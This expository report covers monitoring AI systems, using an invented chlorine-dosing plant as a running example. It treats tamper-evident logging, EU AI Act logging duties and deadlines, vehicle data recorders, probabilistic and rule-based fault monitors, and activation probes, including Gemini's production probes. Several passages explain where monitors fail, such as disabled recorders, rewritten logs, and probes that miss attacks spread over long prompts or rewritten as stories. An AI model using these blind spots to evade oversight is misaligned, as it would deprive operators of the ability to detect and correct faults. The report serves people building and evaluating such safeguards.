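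But a forger who can rewrite everything can also recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer less than a second for a log as small as the plant's. To guard against this, the operator regularly sends the latest hash to somebody outside the forger's control, such as the regulator or another company. The recipient doesn't need to see the log. If the plant sends a hash every evening, a forger can change at most that day's ten readings and doses without contradicting a hash the recipient already holds. Missing entries at the end of the log are also hard to notice between hash deliveries, since no later entry refers back to them.

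The chain can preserve an entry that is false, such as a wrong reading from a dirty sensor. The operator needs to check the sensor with occasional hand samples, and should log these too.

### Whether to continue when logging fails

Disks fill up and network connections drop, so a designer has to decide in advance what the AI system should do when logging stops. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures, for example when the log's memory overflows.

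The right response to a logging failure depends mostly on how much harm a stop would do. The town needs chlorine even when the disk is full, and an abrupt halt at the plant does ten times as much harm as a day with a hidden fault. The controller should therefore keep running while staff write down the readings and doses by hand, which is practical with ten a day. The operator should set a limit, perhaps one working shift, after which staff switch to fixed dosing. A driverless taxi could similarly finish its trip and then accept no new passengers until its recorder works again.

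When an AI agent transfers money or deletes files, a short delay usually does little harm, but the action may be impossible to undo. The designer can therefore block each action until the recorder confirms that it has stored the log entry. A controller that has to react within milliseconds, such as one that operates brakes, should not wait for this confirmation, because a slow disk would delay its response. It should send its records and carry on, at the risk of losing the last few entries in a crash.

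Whichever rule applies, losing the log should raise an alarm. The cause may be the same fault that is affecting the AI system, and someone who wanted to hide an action would start by disabling the recorder. A stopped recorder is easy to overlook because its empty log looks the same as one from a quiet day. Numbering the entries and writing one every few minutes, even when nothing has happened, makes the difference visible.

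### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. These must help people to identify situations in which a system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to follow its performance after sale, and to monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a system in the water supply, so a vendor could comply with quite different logs, some of them useless for a replay.

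Article 19, reproduced on activeMind.legal, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its name) to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, as appliedAI Institute explains. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, and other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period. If the chlorine controller sends its logs to the vendor's computers and the plant keeps no copy, the plant may have nothing to retain, so the operator should ask for a copy in the contract.

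These duties were due to apply to systems in areas such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026)*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, a category that includes the water supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

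The European Union exempts systems already on the market from these duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual units. If the vendor lawfully sold the first unit of its chlorine controller in November 2027, a private water company could buy the same model in 2029 without Article 12 applying to it. For older systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The regulation sets this date in its paragraph on systems already on the market, so a town that buys a new design in 2028 should not rely on it. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead lists the date as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

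The Omnibus also amended the definition of a "safety component", which determines the chlorine controller's status. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A chlorine controller's failure can endanger health, so the operator would be wise to plan for the duties even if the vendor describes the product as only optimizing the dose, which does not count as a safety purpose.

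The Omnibus moved most requirements for machinery, such as factory robots, into separate machinery law. The European Union text requires the Commission to add rules there that reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others, and that apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26 is not among them, so a factory may have robots that can produce logs but no equivalent duty under machinery law to keep those logs.

### The logging standards

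The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and a company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the law. ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act's requirements. Adam Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the December deadline.

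The drafts are already useful as checklists. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 groups the occasions for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For an error, the log should include the code and severity, which operation failed, whether the system tried again, which fallback took over, and who was notified. An operator at the water plant would need this information after a failed hand-over. The ISO/IEC draft also allows the recording rate to change with the situation, for example to rise during a cyberattack.

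### Recorders in automated vehicles

Cars fall largely outside the AI Act's logging articles and have their own recorder rules. *UN Regulation No 157*, in force since 22 January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without further commands from the driver. Cars with these systems carry a "data storage system for automated driving" (DSSAD). In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to explain how to download the DSSAD's data and how long the car keeps it (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

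Unlike the crash recorder described above, a DSSAD mainly stores events, such as the moment when control passes from the system to the driver. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains how this helps an investigator. The hand-over time shows who was driving when an incident happened, and a record that the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre lets the investigator check whether it followed the right procedure. According to a report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group agreed that the DSSAD's main purposes are safety monitoring and identifying who was in control. Courts and insurers may use the data to decide who pays, but the group did not design the requirements primarily for that.

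The rules that the UN adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving much more broadly than Regulation 157, which covers one type of system. UN News (2026) reports that they too require a data storage system, along with continuous monitoring of how the vehicles perform on the road. A near miss may not trigger a crash recorder, and TRL describes the remaining difficulty as choosing data that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

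### Unread logs and private data

Producing a log is usually easier than finding someone to read it. In the invented example of the driverless vehicle, ten triggers a day produce ten minutes of detailed recordings, which one person can easily watch. A fleet of 100 vehicles produces 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Just watching those recordings would take two people more than a full working day. With continuous recording, the fleet would produce 2,400 hours a day. The operator has to decide who reads which part, and how soon, before deciding how much to store.

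More detailed logs also contain more information about people. A car's cameras film pedestrians, and an AI agent's log may contain customers' letters or passwords. The ISO/IEC draft mentions removing identifying details and limiting what the log contains or how long it is kept. Both can conflict with replay. Blurring faces, for example, prevents an investigator from testing how the neural network responded to the original image. One compromise is to encrypt the sensitive part and store it separately, keep only its hash in the chain, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Nobody can then read the data, but the chain stays intact.

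Logs also record what employees do. If managers use the override records mainly to assign blame, employees may hesitate to override the controller when they should.

Reading a log on schedule reveals a fault only after it has started. If the water plant's staff review the log once a week, a fault that starts at a random time will have been running for three and a half days on average when they find it. At the hypothetical rate of 1 unit of harm a day, that is 3.5 units, more than the 2 units that a controlled hand-over would have caused. Daily reading reduces the average to half a unit, provided the fault is visible in the log.

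## Inferring a hidden fault from outside behaviour

Some faults never appear in a log, however often staff read it, so the operator of the invented water plant first has to ask whether a fault would change anything the plant records. If it would, a monitor can combine a series of ambiguous readings into a belief, which is the probability that the system is faulty given everything observed so far.

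### When readings can reveal a hidden state

Control engineers call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over some finite period are enough to work out its internal state. One reading is rarely enough, so the monitor in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) uses a sequence of past readings.

Suppose the chlorine sensor at the water plant reads too high by a constant amount b, so a true level of x gives a reading of x + b (all figures are invented). A reading of 1.0 milligrams per litre could come from a level of 1.0 and no error, or from a level of 0.8 and an error of 0.2. The staff seal the sensor into a sample of the water, in which chlorine decays by 10 percent between readings. The second reading is 0.9x + b, which is 0.1x lower than the first. If the reading falls from 1.00 to 0.92, then 0.1x is 0.08, so the true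 level was 0.8 and the error is 0.2.

The standard observability test for linear systems uses a matrix A, which describes how the state changes from one reading to the next, and a matrix C, which describes how the state produces a reading. For a system with n unknowns, the engineer stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if n of these rows are independent, meaning that none can be built from the others. In the sealed sample the rows are (1, 1) and (0.9, 1), which are independent. In normal operation, however, the controller adjusts the dose to keep the reading at its target, so the level stays constant, both rows are (1, 1), and every reading gives the same equation. The record of doses can't confirm a fault either, because the controller would also lower the dose if the river water became cleaner.

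Diagnosability is a related idea for faults in systems that move between separate states, such as a pump that is running, idle or seized. A fault is diagnosable if it always leads, within a limited number of steps, to a trace (a sequence of observations) that no fault-free run could produce. To test this, an engineer looks for two runs, one with the fault and one without, that produce the same observations indefinitely. If such a pair exists, the fault is not diagnosable. For example, a seized backup pump at the water plant is not diagnosable, because the log looks the same as it would with a healthy backup for as long as the main pump works.

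Better logging of the same signals cannot reveal such a fault. Even if the operator recorded them more often, to more decimal places and in a tamper-proof file, the two explanations would fit equally well. The operator needs a signal that would differ depending on which explanation is true. This may come from another sensor, such as a hand-held test kit, or from an interruption, such as switching to the backup pump for ten minutes. A second sensor of the same make in the same pipe would help less, since it would probably get dirty at the same rate. If the vendor gave access to the controller's internals, activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a neural network's internal numbers, might supply another signal.

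Noise makes strict diagnosability rare, because even a sound controller sometimes produces a strange reading. But a fault that makes strange readings more frequent still leaves evidence, even if no single trace proves it. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sensor has a distinct reading for a dry road but gives the same "icy" reading on ice and off the road. After a dry reading and one icy reading, the probability that the car is off the road is 10 percent. After a second icy reading it is 13/22, or 59 percent, because in their model a car that has left the road stays off it, while a car on ice often returns to a dry stretch.

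### Updating a belief, reading by reading

Van der Maas and Junges calculate these probabilities with a hidden Markov model. Such a model specifies a system's hidden states, the probability of moving from one state to another between readings, and the probability of each reading in each state. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state.

For the water plant, two states are enough: the controller is sound or it is faulty. In the invented example, a fault starts with probability 0.001 per reading and then persists. An odd reading, such as a dose that rises when the chlorine level is already too high, has probability 0.05 when the controller is sound and 0.6 when it is faulty. The monitor repeats three steps at each reading:

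1. **Predict.** A fault may have started since the last reading, so the monitor raises the old belief b to p = b + 0.001 × (1 − b).
2. **Weigh the new reading.** It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state. For an odd reading, this gives 0.6 × p for a faulty controller and 0.05 × (1 − p) for a sound one.
3. **Update.** It divides the figure for a faulty controller by the sum of both figures. The result is the new belief.

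If the belief starts at zero, p is 0.001 at the first odd reading. The two figures are 0.0006 and 0.04995, and the new belief is 0.0006 / 0.05055, or about 1.2 percent. The next readings continue from there:

| Reading | Belief after predicting | Belief after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| First, odd | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Second, odd | 1.3% | 13.5% |
| Third, odd | 13.6% | 65% |
| Fourth, normal | 65% | 44% |

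A fault is still unlikely after the first odd reading because faults are so rare. With ten readings a day, a sound controller produces an odd one about every two days, while a new fault starts about once in a hundred days. Each odd reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 12 (0.6 / 0.05), and each normal reading multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.4 / 0.95), so it takes nearly three normal readings to cancel one odd reading.

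A simpler monitor would raise an alarm after three odd readings in a row. False alarms would be rare, since a sound controller produces such a run only about once in two years. But the next three readings from a faulty controller have only a 22 percent chance of all being odd. If the readings are odd, odd, normal, odd, odd, the simpler monitor raises no alarm, while the belief that the controller is faulty reaches 91 percent.

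The result also depends on the starting belief. A belief of zero is reasonable only immediately after an inspection that would have found any fault. During a long run of normal readings, the belief settles at about 0.07 percent, because a fault could have started recently without showing yet. Three odd readings then raise it to 76 percent, compared with 65 percent when starting from zero. Whether either figure justifies a stop depends on how much harm stopping or waiting would cause.

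### When nobody knows what the system will choose

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for every change of state, but some changes depend on choices for which nobody has reliable frequencies. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an autonomous aeroplane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. The driver may wait or cross, and the aeroplane's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error. The aeroplane has to decide from these reports whether to abort the landing.

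If the driver certainly moves on, the model can give even chances that the vehicle is still at the side or already in the middle. The sensor system reports "middle" with probability 1/3 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. Multiplying each by 1/2 gives weights of 1/6 and 3/8, so after one such report the belief that the vehicle is in the middle is 9/13, or 69 percent. But if the driver may also have decided to wait, each possible decision leads to a different belief, and the monitor has to keep them all. A model that includes both open choices like this and probabilities is called a Markov decision process. The monitor calculates the risk for every possible way of making the choices and reports the highest.

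The chlorine controller could have a similar problem. Suppose it can switch between two modes without notifying the operator, and a fault-free controller produces odd readings with probability 0.05 in one mode and 0.2 in the other (these figures are also invented). After three odd readings, the estimated probability of a fault is 65 percent if the controller was in the first mode throughout, and about 4 percent if it was in the second. A monitor that assumes the worst case reports 65 percent. It won't underestimate the risk as long as the rest of the model is right, but it will raise more false alarms than a monitor that has access to the mode.

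The number of beliefs can grow very quickly. Junges and colleagues reduce it by treating each belief as a point in space and keeping only the corners of the shape the points form, because the highest risk always lies at a corner. Even so, they construct systems with 2n + 1 states where the shape has 2ⁿ corners, so a system with 41 states can require more than a million. Deleting small probabilities to save space is unsafe because a later reading may be possible only in a deleted state, and the resulting error in the estimated risk has no upper limit.

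Their alternative is to build a larger model with a separate copy of every state for each reading so far. Paths that contradict the readings return to the start, and a standard algorithm finds the choices that make the risk highest. The model grows with every reading, but the calculation time grows only polynomially. Junges and colleagues compared the methods on 50 simulated traces for each test system, with one second allowed per reading. On the two harder versions of the airport system, tracking beliefs failed on all 50 traces, while the alternative completed all 50 up to 100 readings. But on a system of two robots with about 377,000 states, tracking beliefs completed every trace and the alternative missed a few. The number of states matters less than how many remain possible after the readings. Calculation time is a greater concern for a landing aeroplane than for the water plant, which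 takes ten readings a day and has plenty of time for either method.

### Learning the probabilities from data

The operator of the water plant can estimate the 0.05 chance of an odd reading from a sound controller fairly well, because a year's log contains 3,650 readings, almost all from a sound controller. The 0.6 chance for a faulty controller is much harder to estimate. If the log contains only ten readings from confirmed faults, and six of them were odd, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for that chance runs from 26 to 88 percent. After three odd readings, the belief that the controller is faulty would be 15 percent at the low end of that interval and 85 percent at the high end, a range the operator can't see if the monitor shows only "65 percent".

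*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by learning a range for each probability. Every range starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as simulated runs supply data. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any combination of values within the ranges would produce. The learning program tests the monitor on new traces, finds those for which the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and runs more simulations in the same region. This matters for rare situations, which random simulations seldom reach.

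The team compared the interval monitor with an ordinary hidden Markov monitor learned from the same amount of data, and judged both against an ideal monitor that uses the true model. In a typical test, one robot watches another to avoid a collision. The ordinary monitor underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces in this test, while the interval monitor almost never did. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a system designed to contain very unlikely regions, the ordinary monitor rated some high-risk traces as low-risk.

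The results were weaker where the model was too simple. Skurka and colleagues repeated several tests with some of the system's variables withheld from the learning program. In one, a version of the board game Snakes and Ladders, the interval monitor, like the ordinary one, substantially underestimated the risk, though on fewer traces. Wide ranges protect against uncertain probabilities but not against a missing state. The team also had less success with larger airport systems, where one test did not finish within twelve hours. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the largest systems because every method they tried was far from the ideal monitor.

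The method also needs a list of the possible hidden states, made in advance, and simulated runs in which those states are visible. The vendor of a sealed controller might be able to provide both, but the plant's operator could not. In one test, each estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary monitor. The extra time does not matter at a water plant, but it could in a car.

Van der Maas and Junges assume, by contrast, that the hidden Markov model is fully known, and try to prove that a monitor makes no mistakes. Their monitor is a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state with each reading and raises an alarm in certain states. It does no probability calculations while it runs, so it suits devices with little computing power. A learning program proposes an automaton, and a second program searches for any sequence of readings on which the automaton would miss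 an alarm or raise a false one. If the search finds such a sequence, the learning program corrects the automaton and the search is repeated.

For the icy road, the search confirms that an alarm after two successive icy readings is right for every trace of up to three readings, if the acceptable risk is 25 percent. In larger tests, the proofs covered up to 10²² possible traces. Van der Maas and Junges also learned monitors by testing up to 100,000 random traces instead of searching for errors systematically. In 6 of 38 tests, the resulting monitor missed alarms. Random tests are poor at finding dangerous sequences that rarely occur.

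The proof is valid only for a limited number of readings, often about ten in the tests, which would cover one day at the water plant. Longer periods take much longer to check. Even for the icy road example, which has three states, a check for false alarms over 25 readings took more than 20 minutes. The proof also applies only to the model, so if real roads or controllers behave differently, an automaton that the proof shows to be error-free can still miss a fault.

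### Predicting violations with conformal guarantees

A predictive monitor raises an alarm before a safety limit is broken. Simulating the possible futures while the system runs would usually take too long, so Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti trained neural networks on simulations run beforehand. In one design, a single network predicts directly from the noisy readings whether the system will become unsafe within a set time. In the other, one network reconstructs the hidden states and a second makes the prediction from them. The two-step design tended to do better. In most of the six simulated systems, the predictions were more than 99 percent accurate.

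Cairoli and colleagues add conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of cases with known outcomes to show how far a prediction can be trusted. In an invented example, the operator of the water plant has 1,000 past cases and notes the probability the network gave to the actual outcome of each. If that probability was below 0.3 in 50 cases, or 5 percent, the operator sets the limit at 0.3. For a new case, the monitor keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives a violation a probability of 0.1, only "no violation" remains. If it gives 0.4, both outcomes remain, and the prediction is too uncertain to use alone.

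The set of remaining outcomes contains the true one in about 95 percent of cases. This holds for a finite number of calibration cases and for any type of network, so the guarantee is stronger than an ordinary accuracy figure. But it is an average over all cases. If violations make up 1 percent of cases, a monitor that misses every one can still meet the guarantee by being right in the other 99 percent. The operator could calibrate violations separately, but would need enough recorded violations.

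The guarantee also requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Successive readings from one machine are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues found that the guaranteed rate still held on their sequential test data. This is encouraging for similar systems, but it is an experimental result, not part of the guarantee. If the operator calibrated the monitor on summer water, the guarantee does not apply in winter.

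Training and calibrating the monitor also requires a way to determine the true outcomes. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, call the tool that does this an oracle. It is usually a simulator or a program that checks a mathematical model. The guarantee covers only the monitor's agreement with the oracle. If the simulator leaves out the way chlorine decays in old pipes, the monitor can agree with it 95 percent of the time and still make wrong predictions about the town's water.

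Randomness also makes hidden faults harder to infer. Skurka and colleagues tested a conformal monitor on their own systems and found it much less accurate than their interval monitor. They attribute this to the conformal monitor's design, which was meant for systems whose present state fully determines their future.

### Checking outputs against rules

An operator who has no reliable probabilities can still write down what the system must never do. At the water plant, a rule might forbid the dose from falling while the chlorine level is below its target. A monitor can check this rule using only the readings and doses, and its alarm identifies which rule the controller broke.

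*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, a framework for monitors of this kind. Engineers write a safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured values change over time, and software turns the requirement into a small monitoring program. The program monitors the AI system's inputs and outputs, and a violation triggers a prepared response, such as switching to a simpler controller.

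They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. The safety requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the network failed the requirement 31 times without any error message, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5 percent). In one of them, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the network.

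The 93.5 percent figure is based on only 31 failures, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 percent. There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 such trips a day would have 36 false alarms daily. Yang and Wang report no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where a monitor would be most likely to react to harmless disturbances.

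The two missed failures show a limit of rules about outputs. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects that the network had classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover the misclassified person. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. The monitor can check that rule in a simulator, because the simulator records which objects are people. On a road it would need another source of that information, such as a heat-sensing camera, because, as with the backup pump, a more careful rule about the same signals would not be enough.

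Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a larger set of rules for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The monitor has no access to the true position, so it reads the aircraft's own signals once a second and checks them against 28 rules. Under one rule, the aircraft must not be right of the centre and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. Others require that the network's estimates neither freeze nor jump about, that the camera image be sharp enough, and that the aircraft start from a position from which simulated runs had succeeded. The rules allow short lapses to avoid too many false alarms.

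The aircraft has two networks for the same task. The first is generally better but fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the camera lens. The second performs less well overall but is less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears on those parts of the lens, the monitor switches to the second network, and if neither network meets the rules, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule limits how often it can switch, so that the aircraft does not keep alternating between two controllers. Switching networks is a milder response than stopping, provided that the two networks do not fail in the same conditions.

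The study also includes an example of changed conditions. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m., and its tracking effectively stopped working after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann therefore added a rule that allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The rule is easy to check, but it uses the time of day as a substitute for the sun's position. In another season the shadow would fall at a different hour, and on a cloudy afternoon the rule would keep a working system out of use. They tested the system only in simulation and give no detection rate for the monitor, so the study shows how to build such rules but not how many faults they would catch.

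### When the monitor's own model is wrong

Every monitor covered here depends on a description of the system, expressed as probabilities, past cases or rules. If the description is wrong, the monitor can give a precise but misleading answer without any sign of error.

The hidden Markov monitor at the water plant treats odd readings from a sound controller as independent, but one cause, such as a dirty sensor, may produce several in succession. If a sound controller has a 50 percent chance of giving another odd reading after the first, the second and third are only weak evidence of a fault, because a faulty controller would produce each with a probability of 60 percent, which is not much higher. After three odd readings, the correct probability of a fault is about 2 percent, but the monitor reports 65 percent.

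Conditions can also change after the operator sets up the monitor. If melting snow makes the river water more variable, odd readings from a sound controller might rise from 5 to 15 percent. Three in a row would then occur by chance roughly once a month instead of once in two years. After three such readings, the correct probability of a fault would be about 8 percent, but a monitor using the old probabilities would still calculate 65 percent. A change that makes faults less conspicuous, such as a software update, is more dangerous because the monitor may keep its estimate low while the controller doses wrongly.

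The operator can check some of this from the log. At ten readings a day, the model predicts about 15 unusual readings in a month of normal operation. The chance of 30 or more in such a month is less than one in a thousand, so if the log shows 30, something has changed. The operator can't tell from the count whether the river or the controller is responsible. Hand samples and a sensor check may show which it is. If they don't, the remaining option is to take the controller out of service and test it.

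Inspections also supply the data that the monitor lacks. Each one shows, as far as the test is reliable, whether the preceding readings came from a sound or a faulty controller, and staff can add the result to the log. If one inspection prompted by a 65 percent belief in a fault finds nothing, that proves little, because about a third of such alarms should be false. If nine out of ten are false, the probabilities are almost certainly wrong, and the operator should re-estimate them before relying on the monitor to stop the controller.

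## Using signals from inside the model

An outside monitor can check only an AI system's inputs and outputs. An engineer with access to the model can also measure how far an input is from the training data, how uncertain the model is, and how closely its activations resemble those from known problem cases. Some language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the engineer can read these steps, known as the chain of thought. All four signals are available while the system runs, sometimes before a wrong output takes effect.

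### Distance from the training data

A network trained on summer photographs may fail to recognize a pedestrian in a winter coat. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution because it differs from the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, describes several kinds. Fog or a defective camera alters the image but not what it shows. An overturned truck is a familiar object in an unusual position. A dog crossing the road may belong to none of the categories the network has learned, in which case the network cannot classify it correctly.

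Engineers can measure the distance with an auto-encoder, a second network that compresses each image and then rebuilds it. They train it only on normal images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error indicates how unusual an image is. This method needs no access to the monitored network, but the two networks may have learned different features, so the monitored network can still fail on an image that the auto-encoder rebuilds well.

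An engineer with access can measure the distance in the network's own activations instead. If an activation averages 10 on the training images with a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures), a new image that produces 16 is three standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many activations and allows for those that usually rise and fall together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

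Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ lists their averages in training, and Σ is a table of how they vary together. For 8,000 activations, Σ has 64 million entries, which is a lot to store on a small computer in a vehicle. Some monitors save memory by recording only whether each unit was active.

The main limitation is that an unfamiliar input may be harmless and a familiar one may produce an error. The best image classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite is right on nearly 91 percent of test images from the same distribution as its training data. Distance gives little reason to suspect the roughly 9 percent it gets wrong. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches rather than how many unusual inputs it finds.

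### The model's uncertainty

Most classifiers already produce something that looks like a measure of confidence. In the last step, called softmax, the network converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If "road sign" scores 5 and "pedestrian" scores 2, softmax converts these to 0.95 and 0.05. The numbers still add up to 1 if the object is a dog and the network has no category for dogs. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax only rescales scores and often gives far too much confidence to wrong answers.

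Temperature scaling makes the percentages less extreme by first dividing the scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, the road sign gets 82 percent instead of 95. Engineers can choose the constant so that, on past cases, answers with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. But with two categories, scaling doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a correct one still does. A network that takes a pedestrian for a statue with high confidence, as happened in Yang and Wang's simulator, would still raise no alarm.

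Monte Carlo dropout uses more computation to get a better estimate of uncertainty. It runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. If the outputs vary widely, the answer is uncertain. If one run takes 30 milliseconds and the method needs 20 runs in succession (invented figures), the estimate takes 0.6 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres in that time.

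Ferreira and colleagues think a sound estimate of uncertainty would in theory be enough to build a good monitor. In practice, they find the accurate methods too slow for real-time use and the fast ones too unreliable for safety-critical systems. They also find that several published detection methods performed poorly when retested, so buyers should ask for results on data from their own application.

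### Training an activation probe

An activation probe, the small classifier mentioned earlier, works even if nobody knows what each activation means. It only has to find a combination of activations that differs between two groups of labelled examples.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose internals anyone can download. The procedure has five steps:

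1. **Collect labelled runs.** Another language model wrote examples of high-stakes and low-stakes requests. The team removed ambiguous ones, and those that a simple word count could sort.
2. **Take the activations at one layer.** A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer produces a list of activations for each token. The team chose layer 31 of 80 by comparing how well probes worked at different layers.
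3. **Fit a linear classifier.** A training program finds a weight for each activation so that high-stakes examples get high scores.
4. **Set a threshold.** A score above it counts as an alarm. The choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.
5. **Test on shifted data.** The team tested the probes on six other collections, including doctors' notes and conversations about mental health.

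In the simplest design, the probe averages the activations over all tokens and calculates

p = σ(w · x̄ + b), with an alarm if p > τ

where x̄ is the list of averages, w the list of weights, b a constant and τ the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With two activations averaging 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, there is no alarm.

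The probe adds little delay because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. For a layer with 8,000 activations, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 billion. The probe reads a copy of the activations, so the model can keep running, though the response to an alarm might stop it. A probe can also give its score before the answer begins. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reads activations at the last position of a trivia question, just before the model answers.

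McKenzie and colleagues measured their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probes averaged more than 0.91 on the shifted data, about as good as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best text monitor. The probe also reacted to single words, flagging a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit until the team removed the word "emergency".

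Half of the test cases were high-stakes, a share that is unlikely in real use. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes (an invented rate), the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 conversations. Even a correct alarm means only that an error would be serious, not that the model has made one. A probe like this is therefore better for choosing conversations to examine than for stopping the system. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe is used improved it markedly.

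### Probes in production

Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. A simple averaging probe missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of attacks placed in prompts that were hundreds of thousands of tokens long and mostly computer code.

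Averaging explains much of this. Suppose each of 100 suspicious tokens scores 10 and all others score 0. The average is 5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about 0.001 in one of 900,000. A probe that uses the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few may score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also raised a false alarm on 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

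The team chose a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This probe missed 3 percent of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. It also missed 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as a story. If a probe works on one kind of data that differs from its training data, an operator can't assume it will work on another.

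Kramár and colleagues also weighted errors by the harm they do, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of data. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, but a false alarm on a legitimate question about security less than half as much. The weights would have to be very different for an AI system whose missed faults could injure someone.

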